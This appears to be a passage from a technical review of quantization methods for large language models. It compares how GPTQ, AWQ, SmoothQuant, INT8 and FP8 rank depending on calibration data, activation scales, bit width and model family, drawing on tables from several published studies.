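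By contrast, GPTQ's perplexity on LLaMA-7B had a standard deviation of only 0.02 across different samples of C4. The choice of sample is therefore unlikely to explain why three laboratories got 5.94, 6.06 and 6.13 for that model, unless it matters far more when quantizing with one scale per row.

Hu and Ramachandran found much more variation between samples. They calibrated 4-bit models with a group size of 128 on three random subsets of texts and scored them all on the same questions. Scores varied by 0 to 2% for AWQ and by 4 to 24% for GPTQ, with the largest spread on Qwen3-8B. If that percentage is relative to the score, 24% of GPTQ's 0.470 is about 0.11, as much as GPTQ's whole gain over plain rounding on that model. They used only 200 questions per task, so each changed answer affects the score more than in the full test sets that Williams and Aletras used. The newer models may also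 be more sensitive to the calibration sample.

### Text of the wrong kind

Lin and colleagues tested what happens when the calibration texts differ in kind from the texts the model processes later. They quantized OPT-6.7B to 3 bits in groups of 128, calibrating once on PubMed abstracts and once on Enron emails, both from the Pile. They then measured each version's perplexity on held-out samples of both kinds of text.

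| Method and calibration text | Perplexity on PubMed | Perplexity on Enron |
|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, PubMed | 32.48 | 50.41 |
| GPTQ, Enron | 34.81 | 45.52 |
| AWQ, PubMed | 32.56 | 45.07 |
| AWQ, Enron | 33.16 | 44.57 |

Calibrating on Enron instead of PubMed raised perplexity on PubMed by 2.3 for GPTQ and 0.6 for AWQ. Calibrating on PubMed instead of Enron raised perplexity on Enron by 4.9 for GPTQ and 0.5 for AWQ. On PubMed, GPTQ's perplexity is 0.08 lower than AWQ's if both methods calibrate on PubMed, but 1.65 higher if both calibrate on Enron. The result fits the argument from correlations, but the experiment covers only one model from 2022 at 3 bits, and AWQ's inventors ran it.

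Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, found a larger effect on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, which writes out a long series of steps before it answers. They calibrated it on either WikiText-2 or its own solutions to problems from Numina-Math-1.5, a mathematics collection. The scores below are averages over five tests of mathematics, science and programming. The unquantized model averaged 48.72.

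| Method | Calibrated on WikiText-2 | Calibrated on the model's own solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 3-bit weights | 28.25 | 38.07 |
| AWQ, 3-bit weights | 32.76 | 34.56 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 46.11 | 46.97 |

AWQ scores 4.5 points higher than GPTQ with one calibration text, and GPTQ scores 3.5 points higher with the other, so changing the calibration data alone reverses their ranking. Most of GPTQ's gain came from mathematics, where its score on MATH-500 rose from 49.4% to 71.6%. Its score on GPQA's science questions fell from 27.3% to 23.7%. SmoothQuant's results barely changed, as expected at 8 bits, but this version used dynamic activation scales, so the test does not cover static ones.

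Liu and colleagues also compared the activations from the two kinds of text. The outliers were in the same channels and had similar magnitudes, but the mathematics text formed a separate cluster in a plot of the activation vectors. This would explain why AWQ and SmoothQuant, which depend on magnitudes, changed little and GPTQ changed a lot. The plot is only suggestive, since it covers 128 tokens from each source.

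Calibrating on suitable text does not guarantee that GPTQ will outscore AWQ. In Liu and colleagues' main results, the 1.5B model's 3-bit GPTQ score is the same 38.07, so they apparently calibrated GPTQ on reasoning text for those results. Yet on the 8B LLaMA-based model from the same family, 3-bit GPTQ scored 32.73 and AWQ scored 46.31.

### Random tokens and self-generated text

AWQ is more robust to a change of subject in the calibration text than to random tokens. In *Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning*, Williams, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2024) quantized five models to 4 bits with AWQ and GPTQ, using five samples from each of five sources, one of which was tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. Compared with C4, random tokens lowered average accuracy on Gemma 2B, Phi-2, OPT-6.7B and Mistral 7B by 0.2 to 1.0 points for AWQ and by 0.2 to 0.8 for GPTQ.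 AWQ was no more robust to random tokens than GPTQ, probably because they distort the average activation magnitudes that AWQ relies on.

Another source was text that each model generated itself, starting from only the beginning-of-text token. Compared with C4, this text raised GPTQ on Gemma 2B from 58.7% to 59.9% and AWQ from 59.5% to 59.8%, so AWQ's lead disappeared. On Mistral 7B, it lowered GPTQ from 66.8% to 65.9% and left AWQ almost unchanged, so AWQ's lead grew from 0.3 to 1.1 points. Across all five sources, results on Gemma 2B varied by 2.0 points for GPTQ and 0.6 for AWQ.

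Kurtić and colleagues found that random tokens were good enough to calibrate the W8A8-INT version of Llama-3.1-8B, but the larger models needed better text even at 8 bits. At 4 bits random tokens reduced accuracy, so they calibrated on OpenPlatypus, a public set of questions and answers. They give better calibration text as one reason for GPTQ's good results. Differences between ordinary text sources are mostly below one point in Williams and colleagues' averages, so better text could plausibly account for GPTQ's 0.8-point lead over AWQ on open-ended tasks at 70B. It is a less convincing explanation for the 2.9-point lead at 8B, although Williams and colleagues' averages are for multiple-choice tasks and may understate the effect on open-ended ones.

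Choosing calibration texts carefully may help AWQ as much as GPTQ. *Coverage-Based Calibration for Post-Training Quantization via Weighted Set Cover over Outlier Channels* (2026) selects 128 texts that together cover a model's outlier channels. Compared with random selection, this raised 4-bit scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, by 1.1 to 1.6 points for GPTQ and 1.2 to 1.5 for AWQ. These gains are large, given that AWQ with random texts lost only 1.5 points on LLaMA-2-13B.

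### Why some studies find robustness and others sensitivity

The clearest evidence on bit width comes from *When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization* (Jiang, Chen and Tian, 2026). The paper compares calibrating on generic text from the Pile with calibrating on a mixture of Pile text and training questions from several benchmarks, across six models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, ten tasks and four random samples of calibration texts. The table shows how many points each method gained from the mixture, with Liu and colleagues' result for comparison.

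| Test | Weight bits | GPTQ | AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, six models | 4 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Jiang and colleagues, six models | 3 | +0.23 | −0.04 |
| Jiang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B | 2 | +2.33 | −0.1 |
| Liu and colleagues, 1.5B reasoning model | 3 | +9.8 | +1.8 |

At 2 bits, GPTQ and AWQ severely degraded all six smaller models, which averaged about 31% on the ten tasks, against 64% unquantized. The choice of calibration text made no useful difference to them. For the 70B model, changing the text raised the GPTQ score only from 36.7% to 39.0%, far below the unquantized model's 72.2%. The AWQ figure for that model comes from a single sample.

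GPTQ gained 0.23 points in Jiang and colleagues' test and 9.8 in Liu and colleagues', but both tests were at 3 bits, so bit width cannot explain the difference. The tasks probably explain much of it. Jiang and colleagues mostly used short multiple-choice questions, while Liu and colleagues let the model write up to 32,768 tokens per answer, and one wrong step can spoil a long solution. Liu and colleagues also changed the calibration text more, replacing encyclopedia articles entirely.

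Averaging over tasks can also hide an effect. Jiang and colleagues' largest 2-bit gains came from SignRound V2, which trains the rounding by gradient descent. It gained 1.83 points on average over the six models. On five of them, it gained 3.86 points on the three tasks the mixture targeted but only 0.20 on five unrelated tasks.

A change in layer error does not always affect accuracy. Jiang and colleagues measured the error of their 3-bit models on a fixed set of Pile texts. The calibration mixture raised this error by 7.8% for AWQ and 3.9% for GPTQ, but average accuracy hardly changed. The claim that quantization is robust to calibration data therefore holds fairly well for 4-bit models judged by their average score on short tasks, but much less well for 3-bit GPTQ models that write long answers.

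Calibrating every method on the same text can still favor some methods over others. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* reports that the best text depends on the method and on whether the goal is accuracy or agreement with the unquantized model. Using the same text for all methods compares them under only one condition. Finding the best text for each method shows what it can achieve, but takes more tuning.

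### How many texts, how long and in what format

One segment of 2,048 tokens cannot determine all the correlations among 4,096 inputs, because it supplies at most 2,048 independent directions. GPTQ still runs because damping fills in the rest. On LLaMA-7B, Williams and Aletras measured a GPTQ perplexity of 6.13 with one segment and 5.90 with 128, while SpQR stayed at about 5.74 throughout. Lin and colleagues report that on OPT-6.7B at 3 bits, AWQ with 16 segments beat GPTQ with 192. More text does not seem to help AWQ much. In *Enhancing Post-Training Quantization via Future Activation Awareness* (2026), AWQ's perplexity on Qwen2.5-7B was 8.09 with 16 samples, 8.21 with 32, 8.01 with 64 and 8.16 with 128.

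Longer segments can matter when the activations are quantized. Liu and colleagues tested this with FlatQuant on the 1.5B reasoning model at 4 bits throughout. The average score was 32.5 with segments of about 2,000 tokens, 38.4 with 4,000 and 43.0 with 8,000. This model has extreme outliers in its attention layers, and its position encoding shifts these outliers between channels as the text gets longer, so short segments don't include the later patterns. Liu and colleagues did not run the same test for GPTQ, AWQ or SmoothQuant.

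There is less evidence on chat-formatted text. Williams and Aletras calibrated Vicuna, a chat model made from LLaMA, only on ordinary prose. GPTQ's scores varied by 0.9 to 1.3 points for both the LLaMA and Vicuna families, so chat training alone did not make the model more sensitive to calibration data, at least on short tasks. The reasoning experiment changed both the subject and the style of the text, so it does not isolate the effect of format. Williams and Aletras also used only English text. *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) separately examines the mix of languages in the calibration set.

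### Overlap with the test

Calibration text that resembles the test questions can favour a method, as when the SmoothQuant+ team calibrated on HumanEval's problem descriptions. Calibration adjusts how the weights are rounded, so it is unlikely to teach a model many new answers. Jiang and colleagues tested this by marking wrong answers as correct in their calibration questions. SignRound V2 kept about 90% of its gain, which suggests that the subject and format of the questions mattered more than the marked answers. However, the correct answers were still among the options.

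Calibration texts taken from a benchmark's training questions can still overlap with its test questions. Jiang and colleagues used such texts and found that parts of their calibration files matched test questions and some of HellaSwag's sentence endings. Some of the matches may be generic phrases, and they did not measure how removing the matches would change the scores. Williams and Aletras avoided evaluation data. They also recommend publishing the calibration texts themselves, because the same random seed can select different texts in another version of the software.

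## Why SmoothQuant, INT8 and FP8 change places

GPTQ, AWQ and SpQR leave the activations in 16 bits. SmoothQuant and most FP8 recipes convert them to 8 bits, so anyone testing these methods must also choose when to compute the activation scales, how many numbers share each scale, and which multiplications to convert. Depending on these choices, 8-bit integers (INT8) can match FP8 or do much worse.

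### Why activations are harder than weights

Weights are fixed, so a program can take hours to round them. Activations change with every token, and Xiao and colleagues report that their outliers become a systematic problem in models above about 6.7 billion weights. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (*Revisiting Block-based Quantisation*, 2023) ran 128 text samples through OPT-6.7B and found that the variance of most activations rose from layer to layer, while the variance of the weights stayed small. The rise was clearer in larger models.

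Giving each channel its own scale would handle these outliers, but fast integer routines can't use per-channel scales. Xiao and colleagues simulated this approach on OPT-66B, which had an average accuracy of 69.5% on four tasks before quantization. With INT8 activations, its accuracy was 69.4% with one scale per channel, 33.1% with one per matrix and 32.9% with one per token. A practical recipe therefore has to shrink the outliers, as SmoothQuant does, or use a format that tolerates them, such as FP8.

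### Rounding error in INT8 and FP8

Suppose activations of 100, 30, 1 and 0.3 share one scale. The INT8 step is 100/127 ≈ 0.79. For FP8, the software multiplies each activation by 4.48, so that 100 becomes 448, the format's largest value. It then rounds the results and divides them by 4.48.

| Activation | After INT8 | Error | After FP8 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0% | 100 | 0% |
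| 30 | 29.92 | 0.3% | 28.57 | 4.8% |
| 1 | 0.79 | 21% | 1.004 | 0.4% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 100% | 0.307 | 2.3% |

The INT8 error is at most half a step, or 0.39, whatever the size of the number. That hardly matters for the 30, but the 0.3 rounds to zero. The FP8 error grows with the number. With three mantissa bits, it is at most 1/17 of the value, about 6%, for numbers larger than about 0.0035 in this example.

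FP8 is therefore not always more accurate than INT8. In the table, its squared errors add up to 2.04, nearly all from the value 30, while INT8's add up to 0.14. But a real activation matrix can have thousands of values near 1 for every value near 100, and around 1 the average squared error is about 0.05 for INT8 and 0.001 for FP8. INT8 would be more accurate if the values were spread evenly, with no outliers. SmoothQuant is designed to bring the activations closer to that condition.

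Without smoothing, INT8 can do far worse than FP8. When Zhang and colleagues quantized the weights and activations of OPT-6.7B to plain 8-bit integers, its perplexity on WikiText-2 rose from 10.86 to about 3,770. With an 8-bit floating-point format almost identical to E4M3, perplexity was 10.99.

### The smoothing exponent

SmoothQuant's exponent α trades rounding error in the activations against rounding error in the weights. The table gives the rounding steps for two input channels whose activations peak at 100 and 1 and whose weights both peak at 1, when the activations share one scale and a row of weights shares another.

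| α | Activation peaks | INT8 activation step | Weight peaks | 8-bit weight step | 4-bit weight step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 and 1 | 0.79 | 1 and 1 | 0.008 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 10 and 1 | 0.079 | 10 and 1 | 0.079 | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 2.5 and 1 | 0.020 | 40 and 1 | 0.31 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.008 | 100 and 1 | 0.79 | 14 |

At α = 0.8 the activations round well, but any weight below 0.16 in the second channel becomes zero even at 8 bits. So the best exponent depends on how severe the outliers are. On OPT-175B, Xiao and colleagues found that only values between 0.4 and 0.6 preserved accuracy. The Llama models have milder outliers, which can move almost entirely into the weights without enlarging them much. The same team used 0.85 for Llama-2-7B, 0.9 for Llama-2-70B and 0.6 for Falcon-7B. A comparison that applies one exponent to every model will probably suit some better than others.

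The last column shows why SmoothQuant is a poor choice for 4-bit weights. At α = 0.5, every weight below 0.7 in the second channel rounds to zero, whereas without smoothing only those below 0.07 do. Some comparisons include SmoothQuant in this setting anyway. Liu, Oğuz and colleagues (2023), in *LLM-QAT*, used it as a baseline for their own method, which retrains the model while quantizing it. These are average accuracies on eight common-sense tasks:

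| Format | LLaMA-7B, RTN | LLaMA-7B, SmoothQuant | LLaMA-13B, RTN | LLaMA-13B, SmoothQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unquantized | 66.2 | 66.2 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| W8A8 | 65.6 | 66.1 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| W4A8 | 61.9 | 60.6 | 66.4 | 63.7 |
| W4A6 | 58.9 | 59.5 | 61.0 | 62.3 |

SmoothQuant matches or beats plain rounding (RTN) at W8A8, loses to it at W4A8, and beats it again at W4A6. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, the weights are the main source of error, and smoothing makes them harder to round accurately. When the activations are cut to 6 bits, they become the main source of error again. The W4A8 results alone would make SmoothQuant look worse than RTN, although it was designed for W8A8.

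### Static and dynamic scales

A static scale can clip large activations and round small ones too coarsely. If the largest activation in the calibration texts is 100, the INT8 step is fixed at 0.79. The software then clips a later activation of 150 to 100. If a later token's activations peak at only 10, the step is still 0.79, whereas a dynamic scale would have reduced it to 0.079.

Xiao and colleagues tested three kinds of activation scale after smoothing. The figures are average accuracies on four tasks, and the tasks for GLM-130B differ from those for the other two models.

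| Model | Unquantized | Dynamic, one per token | Dynamic, one per matrix | Static, one per matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 71.6 | 71.2 | 71.1 | 71.1 |
| BLOOM-176B | 68.2 | 68.3 | 68.4 | 67.4 |
| GLM-130B | 73.8 | 73.7 | 72.5 | 72.8 |

Static scales lowered BLOOM-176B's accuracy by 0.8 points, which SmoothQuant attributes to differences between the calibration texts and the test texts. For GLM-130B, setting the static scales also required clipping the top 2% of tokens. Dynamic per-token scales are the safest choice in the table and add little runtime. On OPT-30B, a pass over 512 tokens was about 7% slower with dynamic scales than with static ones, but still faster than at 16 bits.

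FP8 depends less on this choice. For most of their FP8 models, Lee and colleagues used the coarsest arrangement, with one static scale per weight matrix and one per activation matrix. Kurtić and colleagues used one weight scale per output channel and dynamic activation scales per token. On the V2 leaderboard average for Llama-3.1-70B, FP8 lost 0.03 points in the first study and nothing in the second. On the 8B model, it lost 0.7 points with static scales and gained 0.3 with dynamic ones. That difference is too small to attribute to the scales, because much else differed between the studies.

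### Which multiplications the label covers

A Transformer layer in OPT contains eight large matrix multiplications. Six multiply activations by weights. The other two, both in attention, multiply activations by activations. The first multiplies queries by keys, and the second multiplies the resulting attention scores by values. The SmoothQuant paper describes a model that runs all eight in INT8, but Zhang and colleagues found that the released code quantized only six and left the two attention products in floating point. Those two products account for about a fifth of the arithmetic in OPT-6.7B's self-attention.

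Zhang and colleagues changed the code to quantize all eight, as their 8-bit floating-point models do, and measured perplexity on WikiText-2 again.

| Model | Unquantized | SmoothQuant, released code | SmoothQuant, all eight | 8-bit floating point, all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 14.62 | 14.62 | 17.97 | 15.03 |
| OPT-2.7B | 12.47 | 12.50 | 26.88 | 12.73 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 10.85 | 42.90 | 10.99 |

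SmoothQuant beats the floating-point format on all three models with the released code, but loses on all three by a wide margin with the amended code. The ranking depends entirely on two multiplications that the label "W8A8" does not specify.

The amended figures need some caution, because Zhang and colleagues were promoting a rival format and had to write the missing part of SmoothQuant themselves. Their version uses one dynamic scale per activation matrix. In that setting, Xiao and colleagues report a perplexity of 11.14 for OPT-175B, compared with 10.99 for the unquantized model. That is hard to reconcile with the rise from 10.86 to 42.90 that Zhang and colleagues report on a much smaller model. Either the published SmoothQuant results came from partly quantized models, or the amended code handles the attention products worse than it could.

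Attention scores are hard to represent accurately in INT8. They add up to 1 for each token, so in a passage of 2,000 tokens they average 0.0005. If the largest score in the matrix is close to 1, the INT8 step is about 0.008, and every score below 0.004 rounds to zero. This may be why the amended model did so badly on perplexity, which Zhang and colleagues measured on 2,000-token passages, but lost only 1.2 points on five tasks with short prompts (72.2% against 73.4%).

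On those tasks the floating-point model scored 70.5%, behind the amended SmoothQuant. It trails only because of SST2, a test of whether a film review is positive, where it scored 62.2% and the unquantized model scored 76.5%. On the other four tasks, the unquantized model averaged 72.7%, the floating-point model 72.6% and SmoothQuant 72.4%. The two quantized models therefore rank in opposite orders on perplexity and accuracy, and the accuracy order depends on SST2 alone.

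Kurtić and colleagues quantized only the multiplications by weights, in both INT8 and FP8. Their comparison of the two formats is therefore fair, but their INT8 scores can't be compared with those of a model with all eight products quantized.

The label also omits the precision of the key-value cache, which holds the model's attention data for earlier tokens. In *LLM-QAT*, Liu and colleagues kept LLaMA-7B at W8A8 but stored this cache in 4 bits. Accuracy fell from 66.1% to 53.5% with SmoothQuant and from 65.6% to 47.4% with plain rounding. An 8-bit cache did not reduce accuracy with either method.

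### The 405B conflict

On models of up to 70 billion weights, INT8 and FP8 often swap places because their scores are nearly equal. Kurtić and colleagues also tested six DeepSeek-R1-Distill reasoning models, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, on mathematics and science problems. FP8 had the higher average on four models and INT8 on two. The largest gap was 1.7 points, on the smallest model.

On Llama-3.1-405B, however, Lee and colleagues found a collapse and Kurtić and colleagues did not. The table gives the V2 scores. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options, and MATH level 5 is a set of difficult competition problems.

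| Test | Lee, FP8 | Lee, SmoothQuant | Kurtić, FP8 | Kurtić, INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 59.7 | 18.2 | 59.4 | 58.4 |
| BBH | 65.2 | 54.5 | 67.1 | 66.7 |
| GPQA | 27.4 | 16.7 | 18.9 | 20.4 |
| IFEval | 72.4 | 70.3 | 86.8 | 86.9 |
| MATH level 5 | 35.9 | 35.0 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| MuSR | 17.8 | 18.6 | 20.8 | 19.2 |
| Average | 46.4 | 35.6 | 48.7 | 47.9 |

In Lee and colleagues' results, SmoothQuant scores 10.9 points lower than FP8. MMLU-Pro, BBH and GPQA account for 10.5 of those points, and MMLU-Pro alone accounts for 6.9. The unquantized model scored 60.0 on MMLU-Pro and the SmoothQuant version scored 18.2, but on the hard mathematics test the score fell only from 37.1 to 35.0. Lee and colleagues did not measure the unquantized model's scores themselves. On the older V1 leaderboard, SmoothQuant lost 10.7 points on MMLU and at most 2.2 on any other test.

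Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to scale, arguing that SmoothQuant was designed for the activation ranges of models up to the size of OPT-175B and misses something that matters at 405 billion weights. The SmoothQuant paper offers some evidence against this, since it includes a larger model, MT-NLG 530B, which averaged 73.1% both before and after quantization. But that average covers only four tasks and could have missed a similar failure. Lee and colleagues ran two of the four, HellaSwag and Winogrande, on the 405B model, and SmoothQuant stayed within a point of the unquantized scores on both.

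Kurtić and colleagues blame poor tuning and present their own 0.7-point gap as the correction. But their 405B model used GPTQ weights and dynamic per-token activation scales, without SmoothQuant. They used SmoothQuant only on the 70B model, where the simpler recipe lost noticeable accuracy. Their result shows that INT8 can work at 405B, but it doesn't show that SmoothQuant works at that size. It also suggests that the need for smoothing doesn't simply grow with model size, since only the 70B model needed it.

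There are several reasons to suspect the recipe. Lee and colleagues smoothed with α = 0.8, their default for every model except the small Llama-3.2 ones, and then applied GPTQ. The printed recipe has two GPTQ steps in a row, which may be a misprint or a record of two alternatives. The third version of their paper lists SmoothQuant's calibration data as random tokens at 8B and a set of questions and answers at 70B, but has no entry for 405B. They have revised the paper since, most recently in June 2025. Random tokens, if used at 405B, would be a plausible cause, because Kurtić and colleagues found them good enough only for the 8B model. Static activation scales are a less likely cause, since the LLM Compressor preset named in the recipe normally computes the scales dynamically.

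The losses also look more like a fault than a general loss of precision. Precision loss severe enough to remove two thirds of a model's MMLU-Pro score should not leave its mathematics score nearly intact, because solving a competition problem takes many tokens, all computed by the same quantized layers, and one wrong step can ruin the answer. In the same study, an 8-bit GPTQ version of the 70B model collapsed on GPQA with its activations still in 16 bits, so activation outliers can't explain every odd result there.

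Size may still have some effect. Kurtić and colleagues' INT8 models kept 100.3% of the baseline score on V1 at 8B, 99.9% at 70B and 99.3% at 405B, and the 405B model lost 3.1 points on the hard mathematics. But its average loss was about a point, and the mathematics test is not the one on which scores collapsed in the other study. A poor recipe or a software fault more likely explains the 10.9-point loss, but neither paper isolates the cause.

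Three checks would settle the question, all on the same 405B model with the same evaluation software:

1. Score Lee and colleagues' converted model again. If MMLU-Pro recovers, the fault was in the scoring.
2. Apply the smoothing and leave everything in 16 bits. Smoothing should not change the output before rounding, so any real drop would point to a software error.
3. Build INT8 models with the same GPTQ settings and good calibration text, one without smoothing and the others at several values of α. If every smoothed model collapses and the unsmoothed one does not, SmoothQuant has a problem at this scale. If only some settings fail, the recipe was to blame.

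MMLU-Pro alone would be enough for this. With a gap of 40 points, 400 questions per model would give a clear answer.

### From FP8 to microscaling and 4-bit floating point

Newer formats address the outlier problem by giving each small block of numbers its own scale. In microscaling (MXFP), 32 neighbouring numbers share an 8-bit scale, so 4-bit numbers take 4.25 bits each. NVIDIA's NVFP4, which its Blackwell chips support, uses blocks of 16 and takes about 4.5 bits per number. The blocks run across the channels, and the hardware applies their scales during the multiplication, which the older integer routines could not do. An outlier channel therefore reduces the precision of only the numbers in its own block instead of a whole row.

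Numbers that share a block with an outlier still lose accuracy. The 4-bit format in MXFP has only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. If a block contains an activation of 100, a scale of 16 turns it into 96, and every activation below 4 in magnitude becomes zero. In a block whose largest activation is 1, a scale of 0.25 keeps the 1 exactly and rounds 0.3 to 0.25. Even without outliers, rounding can change a number by up to 20%, compared with about 6% in FP8.

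Zhang and colleagues tested a predecessor of these formats in 2023, in which each block of 16 integers shares an exponent. On OPT-6.7B, the 6-bit version had a perplexity of 10.90, slightly better than the 8-bit floating-point format at 10.99, and it needed no smoothing or calibration. The 4-bit version reached 13.59, so small blocks alone did not preserve accuracy at 4 bits.

At 4 bits, the format still has to be combined with an algorithm such as FlatQuant, which did best at W4A4 in the 2026 Huawei benchmark. FlatQuant learns a transformation of each layer's inputs that evens out the activations, a more flexible version of SmoothQuant's channel scaling. Liu and colleagues, in their 2025 study of reasoning models, also found it the best method when both weights and activations were quantized. The earlier comparisons list smoothing and floating-point formats as rivals, but they are now used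 together in the same model.

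## Which models and bit widths are tested

A study can rank quantization methods only when quantization degrades the model enough that some methods fall short of the unquantized model, but not so much that every method fails. Whether a test falls in this range depends on the number of bits and on the model.

### Ties at 8 bits, collapse at 2

*An Empirical Study of Qwen3 Quantization* (2025) covers the whole range of bit widths on one model, Qwen3-14B, with 16-bit activations. The unquantized model's accuracy, averaged over six tests, was 73.7.

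| Weight bits | RTN | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 73.6 | 73.8 | 73.7 |
| 4 | 66.6 | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| 2 | 36.8 | 36.9 | 36.4 |

At 4 bits, AWQ and GPTQ beat plain rounding (RTN) by more than 5 points but differ from each other by only 0.2. At 2 bits, scores were 21 to 26% on three of the six tests and 42 to 54% on the other three, about the same as guessing on questions with four and two options, respectively.

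The tie at 8 bits holds on other models. Hu and Ramachandran quantized eight models to 8 bits with RTN, GPTQ and AWQ, and every version scored within 0.007 of the unquantized model on their CORE scale. The tie also roughly holds when the activations are in 8 bits. In a 2025 study of reasoning models, Liu and colleagues quantized the weights, activations and key-value cache of Alibaba's QwQ-32B. QuaRot, which rotates the activations to spread out their outliers, beat FlatQuant by 1.0 point at 8 bits but lost to it by 6.2 points at 4 bits.

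*Evaluating Quantized Large Language Models* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2024) compared RTN and AWQ at 3 and 2 bits on GSM8K, a set of primary-school arithmetic problems.

| Model | Unquantized | RTN, 3 bits | AWQ, 3 bits | RTN, 2 bits | AWQ, 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 26.8 | 15.6 | 18.7 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 42.8 | 28.4 | 32.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 59.1 | 50.9 | 56.4 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

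AWQ is clearly better than RTN at 3 bits, and neither method produces a usable model at 2. One method can still appear better when both models have collapsed. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, the 2-bit LLaMA2-70B scored 17.0 with RTN and 0 with AWQ, against 79.0 unquantized. Yes/no questions can also hide a collapse. Li and colleagues found that a 2-bit LLaMA2-13B repeated meaningless fragments, but its answer was scored as correct because one fragment contained "No".

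### Small models lose more

Lee and colleagues tested models from 1 to 405 billion weights, so their results also cover the effect of model size. The table gives the change in the V1 leaderboard average. Where there are two GPTQ figures, the first is for AutoGPTQ and the second for LLM Compressor.

| Model | Unquantized score | FP8 | AWQ, 4 bits | GPTQ, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.8 | −0.1 | −5.7 | −10.1 |
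| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.5 | −0.4 | −1.7 | −1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.2 | +0.1 | −1.8 | −1.3 / −2.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 78.8 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 / −0.2 |

The 8-bit format barely lowers scores at any model size. At 4 bits, the 70B model's score barely changes, while the 1B model loses a large share of its score. The largest loss was on GSM8K, where the 1B model fell from 33.4 to 18.0 with AWQ and to 8.0 with "GPTQ". But the "GPTQ" model was made with AutoRound, so the 4.4-point gap in the average is weak evidence about GPTQ. Hu and Ramachandran used LLM Compressor's GPTQ on a Llama-3.2-1B model and found it level with AWQ, at 0.336 to 0.332.

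Their 4-bit results allow a stricter test of whether methods are easier to rank when quantization does more damage. On the three models with about a billion weights or fewer, RTN with groups of 128 lost 0.07 to 0.10, and GPTQ and AWQ each lost 0.013 to 0.046 less. On Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, RTN lost only 0.018, and neither method improved on it by more than 0.009. So GPTQ and AWQ can clearly outperform RTN only where RTN's loss is large.

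However, how badly quantization damages a model does not determine whether GPTQ or AWQ does better. Excluding Qwen3-8B, where GPTQ scored implausibly high, the two methods' scores differed by at most 0.012 on every model, and the gap was no wider on the badly damaged ones. AWQ led on Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3-8B, and GPTQ led on the other five.

### Model families

Much of the early testing of GPTQ, AWQ and SmoothQuant used the first LLaMA models and OPT, a family of models that Meta released in 2022. OPT is unusually hard to quantize. Li and colleagues measured its outliers by kurtosis, the average fourth power of each value's distance from the mean in standard deviations. Kurtosis is 3 for a bell curve and about 1,000 for a list in which one number in 1,000 is 1 or −1 and the rest are 0.

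| Model | Kurtosis of weights | Kurtosis of activations |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 13.2 | 545 |
| OPT-6.7B | 8.7 | 1,563 |
| OPT-66B | 5.2 | 4,945 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 4.9 | 1,167 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 4.8 | 1,279 |

In OPT, larger models have milder outliers in their weights and more extreme ones in their activations. Li and colleagues found that in most families, larger models likewise tolerate weight quantization better and activation quantization worse. With plain rounding, OPT-66B lost a lot of accuracy even at W8A8, where nearly all the other families lost little. Most OPT models also collapsed at 3-bit weights, while most other models collapsed only at 2 bits.

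Testing on OPT models inflates the benefit of any method that handles outliers. In the AWQ paper, RTN at 3 bits raised perplexity by 117% on OPT-6.7B but by only 22% on Llama-2-7B, so AWQ had far more room to improve on RTN with OPT. The early rankings are mainly of historical interest, because they describe models that few people would now deploy.

The ranking of quantization methods can change even between generations of Llama. In Lee and colleagues' V1 results, GPTQ made with AutoGPTQ lost 3.8 points on Llama-2-7B and AWQ lost 1.3. On Llama-3.1-8B, GPTQ made with the same program lost 1.3 points and AWQ lost 1.8.

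Quantization damage is concentrated in fewer layers in Qwen3-8B than in the other models Hu and Ramachandran tested. When they restored layers of their 4-bit models to 8 bits, recovering 75% of the lost score took about half the layers on average. In Qwen3-8B, restoring layers 2, 4 and 6 recovered essentially all of the lost score, although it removed only about 7% of the total rounding error in the weights. A method that quantizes those three layers well could gain a great deal on this model and little elsewhere. That may help explain why GPTQ's result on Qwen3-8B was both its best and its least stable across calibration samples, but Hu and Ramachandran did not test this directly.

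Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their weights. Li and colleagues found that one such model, Mixtral-8x7B, performed about as well as LLaMA2-70B before quantization but was more sensitive to weight quantization, closer to the 7B models. Keeping the routing layer, which chooses the experts, in 16 bits did not improve the model's LAMBADA score, so routing errors are an unlikely cause. The model may be more sensitive because each expert is a small network.

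The comparisons by Lee and colleagues, Kurtić and colleagues, and Hu and Ramachandran include no mixture-of-experts models. The newer *QATFactory* (2026), a framework that trains models to tolerate quantization, covers the mixture-of-experts models Qwen3-30B-A3B and the 230-billion-weight MiniMax M2.7. Its post-training baselines are RTN and GPTQ, so it does not compare GPTQ with AWQ on these models.

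### Reasoning models

Liu and colleagues tested seven reasoning models and reported that quantization reduced accuracy up to four times as much on harder tasks as on easier ones. For example, when quantized with FlatQuant to 4 bits throughout, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost 4.2 points on AIME (120 competition problems), 1.4 on MATH-500 and none on GSM8K.

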